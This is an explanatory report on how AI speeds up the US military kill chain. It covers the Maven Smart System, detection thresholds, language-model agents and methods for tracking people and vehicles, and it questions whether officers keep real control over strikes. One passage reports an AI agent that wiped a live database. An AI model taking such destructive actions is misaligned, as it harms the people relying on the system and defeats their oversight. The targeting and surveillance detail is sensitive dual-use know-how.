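# AI in the military kill chain: faster targeting, intelligence tracking and human authority over strikes

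## What is a kill chain, and what do commanders claim about AI?

A kill chain is the sequence of steps a military follows to find a target, strike it and assess the result. The US armed forces divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most of the work in the early steps is sorting through images, intercepted signals and reports, and software does a growing share of it. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, American commanders said that artificial intelligence had made this work much faster and that a human still decided on every strike.

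The six-step formula is older than the technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces it to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff. Fogleman predicted that by about 2025 American forces would be able to locate, follow and aim at "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". He used the verbs "find, fix or track, and target", and others later added "engage" and "assess".

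### One missile launcher, six steps

Mobile missile launchers are the classic difficult target. A launcher is a truck whose crew hides it in a shed or under a bridge, drives out, fires and leaves. The example below follows an imaginary launcher through the steps in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

**Find.** Before the launcher appears, commanders set priorities, and intelligence staff plan to point sensors at the places where launchers will probably emerge. A drone's camera picks up a long vehicle on a side road. At this stage it is only a potential target, and the staff put it forward for a closer look.

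**Fix.** The staff point more sensors at the vehicle. Analysts have to establish that it is a launcher and not a fuel tanker, and locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. Positive identification happens mainly in this step. It means reaching the required degree of certainty that a proposed target is what people believe it to be and that they may lawfully attack it. The staff also estimate how long the launcher will stay vulnerable, which sets the deadline for the later steps.

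**Track.** A sensor has to keep the launcher in view as it moves. The launcher might pass behind a warehouse, and a long vehicle might come out on the other side. If the sensors lost track of the launcher in between, the staff may need to fix the target again, or even find it again.

**Target.** Staff in the air operations centre choose a weapon and an aircraft. They check the strike against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts harm to civilians and civilian objects. Then they obtain approval to attack. This can be the longest step because it has so many requirements, and it is usually what people mean by "the human decision".

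**Engage.** Someone confirms again that the target is hostile and sends the order to the crew, who must receive and understand it before they attack.

**Assess.** Sensors check whether the launcher is wrecked or needs a second strike. This can be hard. After the 1999 air war over Kosovo, experts had to visit the sites to learn whether NATO had hit real Serbian vehicles or decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

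In real operations, the steps overlap and loop back. An armed drone that spots the launcher may find and fix it almost at once, then attack without a lengthy approval process.

### Planned targets and sudden ones

The launcher is a case of dynamic targeting, which means striking targets that were found, or became important, too late for the planned cycle. Deliberate targeting means planning strikes in advance against known targets. For air forces, the plan is the air tasking order, a schedule that normally covers 24 hours of flying. Each order takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so a headquarters usually has about five at different stages. There may be only minutes to strike a dynamic target. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets, and a building that was not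 a target before can become an urgent one when a particular officer enters it.

The difference matters for human control because it changes who decides and when. In deliberate targeting, the joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, approves the missions beforehand, and engagement authority (the legal and command power to order a particular strike) then normally passes to the aircrew. In dynamic targeting, it should go to whichever command post has the best information about the situation. The commander of the air forces may delegate it to the chief of the combat operations division, while someone above the joint force commander may hold authority over certain sensitive targets. No single person always makes "the final decision", and the time available to make it varies from days to minutes.

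According to Air Force doctrine, a compressed decision cycle brings more risk because it leaves less time for coordination. The doctrine's list of risks includes attacks on friendly troops and harm to non-combatants. The commander has to weigh these risks against the danger of waiting, which in the launcher's case is that it fires a missile.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

AI can enter this process as a decision support system or as an autonomous weapon. A decision support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that Maven was central to the pace of the Iran campaign. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human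 action. This is in substance the Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes. The definition covers weapons that a supervisor can override, if they can also act without the supervisor's input.

In the example, decision support software would mark the long vehicle in the drone's video, propose it as a target and suggest an aircraft. An autonomous weapon would circle over the district, recognise the launcher by itself and dive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites two existing weapons of this kind, the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and the V2U, a Russian munition that reportedly needs no operator after launch. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced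 a command for autonomous and robotic systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But the commanders' claim about the kill chain is mostly about decision support.

With a human *in* the loop, a weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, so the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody needs to approve or supervise the attack. The same machine can run in either of the first two ways. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each engagement.

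These terms are loose. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that they are not universally agreed legal categories. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons directive in 2023, found that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Defense Department policy. Both terms also fit decision support badly, because they describe a person's relation to a weapon, and decision support is used before anyone aims one. A force could keep a human in the loop for every bomb it drops and still leave most of the work of finding, identifying and ranking targets to software.

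### What the commanders say

The best-known version of the claim comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the war against Iran. In a video of 11 March 2026, when his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, he said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and on what not to shoot and when. He also said AI tools could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name the systems. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April he used the familiar phrase, saying "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

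Hegseth took the same position before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April 2026, saying "We follow the law and humans make decisions" and "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, CNN, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). *Hegseth and Caine face 2nd day of questioning on defense budget* (PBS News) reports that one senator had asked about strikes that destroyed schools and hospitals, and that Hegseth spoke of humans in the loop when a second asked whether the Pentagon still had the means to protect civilians. At the same hearing, he listed "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage (Good Morning America, 2026).

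David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain" in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026). He cares whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". This standard is more demanding than Cooper's, because a person can make the final decision, in the sense of giving the last approval, without exercising much judgment.

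### Two claims in one

In these statements, commanders claim both that AI makes the kill chain faster and that humans still make a real decision, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Cooper's claim about time refers to "processes" without saying which steps they belong to. Even if software cuts an hour of sorting video to a few seconds, the launcher's coordinates still need checking, an officer still has to approve the strike and an aircraft still has to fly there. Fast strikes were also possible a generation ago, at least occasionally. During the Kosovo war, the Air Force could redirect a U-2 spy plane, send its pictures to California for analysis, have commanders in Italy decide on a strike and pass the target to waiting aircraft, sometimes in as little as 12 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The more plausible gain from AI is that a headquarters can work at that pace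 routinely and against many targets at once. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts.

The claim about control is harder to test. Everyone agrees that a person gives the last approval, but that does not by itself establish control. In the launcher example, the officer with engagement authority might see an image with a box drawn around a vehicle, the label "launcher", a set of coordinates, a low collateral damage estimate, a recommended aircraft and a warning that the target will move in eleven minutes. She can refuse the strike, but the screen does not show her the other long vehicles that the software passed over, the forty seconds when the truck was hidden from the sensor behind the warehouse, or the age of the map used for the civilian estimate. If the vehicle is actually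 a fuel tanker, the mistake happened two steps earlier, in the fix step, and everything on her screen is consistent with that mistake. Confirming the target again in the engage step will help only if somebody has new information.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, illustrates how early AI can narrow what reviewers consider. In its fictional war, algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where trucks come and go. The army then treats the sites as potential targets. Because the story is invented, it isn't evidence of how often armies make mistakes, but it shows how later reviewers can end up asking whether to strike a site without asking whether anything there deserved suspicion.

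A commander could fairly reply that none of this is new. Officers have always approved strikes based on other people's work, and human analysts mislabel trucks too. As early as 2000, General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, imagined a computer that would assemble most of an air plan and prompt the planner with the question "Do you want to do this or not?" Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that AI and people are both only as good as their data.

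The reply is right about dependence, but it overlooks what slow human staff work provided. An analyst who has watched a truck for an hour can answer questions about it or mention a doubt that isn't in the file. Several people looked before the officer did, and their pace limited how many proposals reached her in a night. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* goes further and argues that AI "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. That seems too strong for decision support, because a person can still reject the recommendation. But the problem is still serious, because software that nominates and ranks targets has already determined which ones get attention by the time anyone with authority looks.

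The two claims can also conflict. If software saves an hour of sorting, a headquarters can give the officer that hour to request another image or speak to an analyst, or it can give her more targets to review. Meaningful human control requires that she have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it. Only the first choice gives her more of these, but Cooper's statement is compatible with either.

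## How does targeting software lead from a sensor to a strike decision?

What the approving officer can know about a target depends on how software and staff divided the earlier work. The Maven Smart System is the main documented case. Its software gathers data, marks possible targets, ranks the weapons that could hit them and passes strike requests between staff. People check the software's labels, decide which objects to propose as targets, approve the strike and judge its result.

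Public evidence on how the software leads from a sensor to a strike decision is uneven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on observation of a development exercise in June 2023, but it omits operational details because the military was still using the system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on Pentagon demonstrations, interviews by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. At least one of Palantir's own demonstrations showed functions that the company was still planning.

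### From drone video to command software

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, founded Project Maven in April 2017. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and he wanted computer vision, software that recognises things in images, to search the footage first. The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor.

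Maven grew from a detection tool into command software largely through Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles that matched the exercises, so soldiers could report a problem and soon try the fix. Probasco counted at least 21 participating companies.

The name Maven now covers two products. NGA Maven analyses imagery and is run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial pictures for the US government. The Maven Smart System combines NGA Maven's detections with other intelligence and supports the decisions that follow. Reports often confuse the two. *AI ‘unchained’* (Breaking Defense, 2025) quotes the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as saying NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, while CSIS gives about the same number for the Smart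 System. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who put the Smart System's users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September.

By November 2024, NGA Maven was already a program of record, a formally approved program in the Pentagon's budget (ExecutiveGov, 2024). In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for the Smart System by the end of September and moved its oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Every US combatant command was using the system by then (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026), and NATO had acquired a version a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026). In October 2026, the Marine Corps gave all of its commands access, including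 the reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

### Putting the feeds on one map

US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The data includes drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many sensors use their own data formats. Before Maven, analysts had to consult several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

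At this step, the software converts the formats and places each item on a shared map. For the missile launcher in the earlier example, an officer could open the drone video, a radar image from an hour before and a written report on the launcher's unit on the same screen. People choose which sources to connect and which to display, and the software limits what each user can open based on their role and security clearance.

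A shared map saves a lot of work moving information between systems, but the sources may still conflict or be out of date. An entry from an old building database looks much like a recent entry unless the display shows its date and somebody checks it.

### From pixels to a label

A detection is an object that a computer-vision model has marked and labelled in an image or video. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. Maven processes this grid with convolutional neural networks, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. These networks pass filters, which are small patterns of numbers, across the image. Each filter produces a high value wherever the pixels match its pattern. The first layer of filters detects simple features such as edges. Later layers combine these results to detect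 larger features, such as a row of wheels or a long flatbed, and eventually whole vehicles.

The last layers produce coordinates for many possible boxes and, for each box, a score for every label the model has learned. One box might score 0.81 for "launcher", 0.14 for "fuel tanker" and 0.02 for "bus". The software then discards boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one and draws the rest.

The filters come from training. People first draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and label each object. Developers then repeatedly run the network on these images, measure how far its output differs from the human labels, and adjust the filters to reduce the error. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Maven. The model can only assign labels that were used in training, so if nobody labelled any fuel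 tankers, it may label a tanker as a launcher.

The number attached to a label is a confidence score. A score of 0.81 means that, by the model's own measure, the pixels strongly resemble the launchers in its training images, not that 81 of every 100 such boxes contain launchers. Developers can measure the real proportion by testing the model on images whose contents they know, but the result is reliable only for similar images. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, writes that the military and the intelligence agencies have limited doctrine for handling confidence scores (Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*).

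Military targets are hard for software to detect. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth estimates that the object his agency needs to identify fills about 0.02% of a satellite image. In a high-definition video frame, that would be a square about 20 pixels wide. Targeting also requires more specific labels than other intelligence work. Pierson notes that "tank" is often enough for general analysis, but a targeting team may have to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90, and opponents modify their equipment and use deception.

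### Missed targets and false alarms

Somebody has to choose a threshold, the lowest score at which the software shows a box. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. The table gives invented results for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Launchers marked | Launchers missed | Other vehicles marked as launchers | Share of boxes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |
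| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 55% |

At the lower threshold, the detector misses one launcher, but analysts have to reject 50 false boxes to find the nine correct ones. At the higher threshold, they have far fewer boxes to check, but the detector misses four launchers. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better model or a better view from the drone.

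The last column also depends on how common launchers are. If there were none on the road, the lower threshold would still produce about 50 boxes, all of them wrong. A detector that does well on test images full of launchers can therefore produce mostly false alarms over an ordinary town.

The best threshold depends on the job. A force that expects a missile attack within the hour may accept dozens of false alarms, while a unit with two analysts may be unable to check 59 boxes before the launcher moves. False alarms are the more dangerous error for civilians, and a low threshold produces more of them for people to catch.

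Human review corrects false alarms better than missed targets. An analyst can reject a false alarm because the software shows it to her. But the software draws no box around a launcher that scored just below the threshold, so she will find it only if she or someone else is still watching the raw video, which is the work Maven is supposed to save.

### Published accuracy figures

The published accuracy figures are old. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training data over-represented deserts, and the success rate dropped elsewhere. According to Manson's book, models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of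 green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

Developers can fix some of these failures. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. But the soldiers had to notice the problem first, and they would have less time to do that in a war than in an exercise.

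These numbers describe earlier models. Today's are probably better, but it is hard to tell by how much because recent official statements have focused on speed and scale. In his interview, Whitworth said that latency, the delay in running images through the models, had improved by 80 percent in a year. Pierson mentions only in passing models that outperform human-only workflows. The NGA checks models before use, and in May 2026 it was inviting companies to a 90-day process for validating theirs, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

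A new percentage would also need a false-alarm rate beside it. The 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often Maven marked something that wasn't there. A developer could raise the share of launchers that a model finds by lowering its detection threshold, but analysts would then get more false alarms.

### From a box to a proposed target

Maven's map outlines potential targets in yellow and marks friendly forces and no-strike zones, such as schools and hospitals, in blue. An analyst looks at the picture behind a yellow box and decides whether the label is right. CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for this check and that the software makes it quick and straightforward. It concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the evidence it gives does not fully support this. The software also makes it easy to confirm a label without looking closely, and only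 a study of the analysts could show whether they do so.

Positive identification requires more than confirming the label. Whitworth, who has worked in targeting for almost 36 years, said he wants "multiple sources overlapping that point to a high-confidence, positive identification". For the launcher, an analyst might compare the drone video with a radar image and an intercepted radio call. Maven helps by bringing these sources together. The analyst still has to check whether they are independent, because a written report that mentions a launcher might be based on the same drone video.

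The next product is a target nomination, a proposal to approve an attack on a particular person or object. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, units practised locating possible targets, removing any that were not valid and lawful, and ranking the rest by priority. The software keeps the target's record and passes it digitally to the next desk. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to work across eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand.

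Sandboxx says Maven nominates targets, while Probasco says its algorithms help soldiers identify and choose them. Probasco's account is more reliable because she watched users at work, whereas Sandboxx relies partly on Palantir's claims. The software can list every detected object that scores above a confidence threshold as a candidate, but whether an object belongs on a target list also depends on how the enemy is using it, the rules of engagement and what the commander wants to achieve.

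### Choosing a weapon

After a user selects a target, Maven shows the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to CSIS, an algorithm proposes and ranks the options. Tom's Hardware reports that this algorithm is called the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" in Palantir's demonstrations and that it also suggests munitions. According to Sandboxx, it also accounts for how each aircraft is loaded and where friendly troops are.

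Suppose the launcher will leave in eleven minutes. An armed drone can strike it in six minutes with a small missile. A fighter can arrive in nine minutes with a heavier bomb but will then need refuelling. A second fighter is fourteen minutes away. A simple ranking program would remove the second fighter, because it would arrive too late, and score the other two options. The drone would rank first if the program gave most weight to speed, and the first fighter would if it gave most weight to destroying the launcher with a single weapon. Whoever sets these weights therefore influences the recommendation the officer receives.

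CSIS and Sandboxx do not list expected civilian harm among the ranking factors, though their lists may be incomplete. CSIS notes that the interface includes information on where civilians are. If the algorithm does leave out civilian harm, the officer has to weigh the collateral damage estimate against an option already at the top of her screen. She might prefer the drone because its small missile is less likely to damage nearby houses, even if the ranking favours the fighter.

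### Approval, firing and assessment

The software then sends the request through the chain of command, and a person approves or rejects it. Probasco says this supports the Army's existing decision process. John Cogbill, a general in the 18th Airborne Corps, said the purpose was to pass targets digitally to a shooter, according to MeriTalk (2024). In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user who picked the target and the weapon can also order the strike. In real operations, that user may not have the authority to engage, and the order must then wait for someone who does.

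Targeting software can also send the order to fire to the weapon. According to Sandboxx, Maven sent fire orders to a HIMARS, a truck that launches rockets, in a 2020 test, and by 2023 the Army had connected Maven to the software that controls its artillery. With this connection, very little has to happen between approval and firing, so people have fewer chances to raise a doubt. Maven is still not an autonomous weapon as long as a person must approve the order before it goes out.

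After the strike, users watch the site through the same feeds. Analysts examine the damage and store their assessment in Maven. The footage is good evidence of whether the weapon hit the vehicle but weaker evidence of whether the vehicle was a launcher, because a burnt-out fuel tanker may look much the same from above.

### What language models add

Computer vision produces boxes and labels. Maven also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which work mainly with text and let people ask questions about what the system has collected. An analyst could type "Where have launchers appeared near this road since Monday?" and get an answer without writing a database query. One reason to want this is the amount of text Maven processes, which officials put at about 6 million pages a day, Terrill reports.

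Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also process thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. He said they could help analysts interpret an opponent's intentions and develop alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. For example, a model might analyze a week of sightings and find that long vehicles return to the same shed every second night. It could then draft one plan to watch the shed and another to strike the launcher on the road. An analyst has to check the pattern, and a commander has to choose a plan or ask for a different one.

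The evidence is stronger for some of these functions than for others. Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe one tool for working with uploaded documents, another that gives assistants access to an organisation's own information, and a third for building functions without writing code. The documents are evidence that Palantir offers these tools, but they don't show how well targeting staff can work with them. CSIS's evidence on drafting plans comes from Batir's account and Palantir's own material, including a 2023 demonstration of planned functions and a March 2026 blog post in which an AI agent recommends next steps from drone detections. The Army also has a planning testbed called COA-GPT, in which leaders can direct the AI by drawing on a shared map (U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*),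 but it is a research project and not a documented part of Maven.

Anthropic's Claude has provided Maven's language functions, but the company's dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use has put that arrangement in doubt. The NGA has also been testing multimodal models, which handle images and text together. Whitworth said in 2025 that at least three such tests were under way and that he expected the models to make positive identification faster and more complete.

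A written summary is harder to check than a box drawn around an object in an image, which the analyst can check by looking at the image. A sentence such as "launcher activity near the river has doubled" might rest on 3,000 detections, many of them false alarms. The number could also have doubled because twice as many drones flew over the river, or because someone lowered the detection threshold. To find out, the analyst has to review the detections and the drones' flight records, which uses some of the time the summary saved.

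### Agents that search without being asked

In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can operate other software. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are among the contractors. MeriTalk lists "predictive targeting" among the uses and describes the agents as human-supervised.

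An agent that scans continuously can start an inquiry without an analyst's question, unlike a chatbot. In the launcher example, it might pick up a new detection, search for earlier sightings, check which aircraft are nearby and send the officer a finished proposal before any analyst has opened the video. People would then get involved later than they do with the rest of Maven, unless the commander requires an analyst to check the detection first.

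The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which fits the definition of a decision support system. But an option presented to an officer can include a target, a weapon and a time. If she gets only one option, with little of the evidence behind it, the software has in practice done most of the selecting. She is much better placed to decide if she gets several options, including one to wait, and can open the sources for each.

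Agents may also not be reliable enough. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP. Sikka argues that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, the small unit of text it processes. If a task needs more computation than the model's tokens allow, he says, the model will inevitably make things up. This argument applies best to a model working alone, because an agent can hand a calculation such as a flight time to an ordinary program. The agent may still choose the wrong program or give it the wrong coordinates.

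Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had seen agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. He also mentioned a company whose agent wiped a live database, and said the danger comes from a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". The department has promised testing and oversight for Agent Network. But staff across the Pentagon are also building their own agents, and a Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network acknowledged that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

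## How do intelligence analysts use AI to identify and track people, vehicles and ships?

Once a truck has been detected in a video frame, an intelligence analyst may still need to know whether it is the one that left a weapons depot yesterday, who drives it and where it will be tonight. AI can help by linking observations from different times and sensors. Each link is an inference that may be wrong, and later inferences depend on earlier ones.

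### More data than analysts can watch

Militaries turned to software because they collect far more intelligence than people can read or watch, as Joseph Votel's account to Task & Purpose illustrates. According to CSIS, some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock, and nobody reviewed the footage.

Satellites collect far more images than analysts can review. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, an American satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says it has a little over 15,000 specialists for all of its work (NGA, 2026). According to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who oversaw the start of Project Maven,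 said that hiring even 1,000 more analysts was "neither realistic nor feasible". Those 1,000 analysts could have reviewed about 3 percent of Maxar's daily images.

The 85-year figure comes from a company that sells imagery and tools for analysing it, and is calculated as if someone had to study every picture. Many satellite pictures show open sea or empty desert, but it is hard to know which ones to skip without first looking at them.

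Intelligence agencies now use AI mainly for this sorting by urgency, or triage. In her *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026), Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, the NGA's director, told Congress that the agency's data will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 and that its analysts already use computer vision for triage. The CIA plans to have AI sort material and point out trends for analysts to review, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI, DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

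### Following places, vehicles and ships

The simplest method is change detection, which compares pictures of the same place taken on different dates. The software lines up two pictures so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground, then marks the differences. If six trucks stood outside a barracks on Monday and 20 on Thursday, software could do most of the counting, and an analyst might infer that the unit is preparing to move. But the trucks could also have come for repairs, and the pictures alone may not show which. Snow, long shadows and ripening crops change pixels too, so developers have to make the software ignore these changes while still detecting a freshly dug trench.

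To follow a vehicle, a tracking program has to work out whether two detections show the same object. It estimates the vehicle's speed and direction, predicts where it should be in the next video frame and looks for a detection near that point. If it finds one, it links it to the earlier detection. After a longer gap, it also compares size, colour and visible damage. The method works best when the vehicle stays in view and few others look like it. The program is most likely to link the wrong vehicles when similar ones change order out of view, as two white pickups might while passing under a bridge.

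Errors build up along a track. If a track contains ten uncertain links, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole track follows one vehicle is only about 60 percent. The track may still look like one unbroken line on a map, so the display needs to mark the weak links for an analyst to check.

The gaps are much longer with satellites. A satellite in low orbit cannot stay above one place and may pass over a given spot only once a day (Defense One, 2025). A ship travelling at 15 knots can cover 360 nautical miles in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 400,000 square nautical miles when the next picture is taken. If a satellite took a picture every two hours, the circle would be 144 times smaller and contain far fewer ships that could be mistaken for the right one. Maxar sells a service called Sentry that is meant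 to shorten the gaps by combining Maxar's images with those of other companies and scheduling observations over important places.

Ships are easier to identify than trucks because most large ones broadcast who they are. Their transmitters send out a name, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Radar satellites can detect ships at night and through cloud, whether or not they broadcast. Software matches each radar contact with a nearby AIS signal, and analysts call a contact without a match a "dark" ship. Its crew may be hiding, but it may also be a small boat that does not have to carry a transmitter, its equipment may be broken, or receivers may have missed its signal in crowded waters. A crew can also broadcast a false position, in which case radar will show empty sea at that position and an unmatched ship somewhere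 else.

### From a phone to a person

People are harder to track than ships because sensors mostly record the things people carry and use. For example, a motorcycle mechanic in a town where an armed group is active leaves records through his phone, his van and his border crossings. An analyst first has to establish that these records belong to one man.

Record matching software compares two records field by field and calculates how much more likely each match is if the records describe the same person than if they describe two different people. Suppose the birthdays in two records of the same person agree 95 percent of the time, allowing for typing errors. Two strangers share a birthday about once in 365 cases, so a match on birthday is about 350 times more likely if the records describe one person. A match on sex is only about twice as likely, so it is much weaker evidence. The software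 combines these ratios into a score, and analysts accept matches above a threshold.

The ratios depend on local facts. Where clerks enter 1 January for everyone who doesn't know their date of birth, many strangers share a recorded birthday, so a match is much weaker evidence. Common names, different spellings in the Latin alphabet and phones shared by a whole family cause similar problems. If the software confuses the mechanic with a cousin with the same name, it may add the cousin's travels to the mechanic's file, and every later method will use the combined record.

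Link analysis maps contacts. Each phone or person is a point, and each call, shared address or money transfer is a line between two points. Analysts look for people close to known fighters and for people who connect otherwise separate groups. They infer association from contact and importance from a central position. A mechanic who repairs motorcycles for both fighters and farmers may therefore look like an important associate of the fighters, and so may a doctor, a taxi dispatcher or a journalist. The number of people also grows quickly with each step. If everyone has 50 contacts and none overlap, one fighter leads to 50 people in the first step, 2,500 in the second and 125,000 in the third.

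A pattern of life is a record of the habitual movements and contacts of a person, vehicle or place. Software can build one by grouping a phone's locations by time. The phone's owner probably lives where it spends most nights and works where it spends most weekdays. After several weeks, the record might show that the owner visits a walled compound every Thursday. An analyst can use it to predict where he will be next Thursday or to infer what he does there. The prediction is usually more reliable, because a regular visit is good evidence that he'll come back but weak evidence of why. Strike planners can also use patterns of life to protect civilians. If they know when children arrive at a nearby school or when a family leaves its house, they can choose another hour or call off the attack.

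Anomaly detection models normal activity and flags departures from it. According to the NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven is used in part to direct analysts to abnormal activity. Analysts of satellite imagery have long worked this way. In SPIE's *Satellite warriors*, the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis describes combining satellite images with ship and aircraft tracking data to follow weapons programmes, and the article notes that most of the work is inference from patterns and departures from them. But unusual behaviour, such as a wedding, a funeral or a family fleeing bombing, isn't necessarily hostile. Models of normal activity also become unreliable in wartime, because one that has learned a town's peacetime habits may flag much of the town when shelling starts.

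The mechanic's phone data now shows contacts with fighters, weekly visits to a suspicious compound and perhaps some unusual trips at night to broken-down motorcycles. His trade explains all of these, but an analyst who receives them as three separate alerts might think that three methods have confirmed each other. The alerts would support each other much better if one came from another kind of source, such as a witness who had seen him carry weapons.

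### Three different questions

Analysts use these methods to answer three easily confused questions: what an object is, who a person is, and whether it is lawful to attack either.

The first question is the best suited to AI because it has a definite answer, such as whether a truck is a missile launcher, and developers can check a model's answers against vehicles whose identity they know. The second question is harder because establishing identity means linking many records over time, but it also has a definite answer. For example, the phone on the screen either belongs to the mechanic or it doesn't, and he is either carrying it today or has lent it to his brother.

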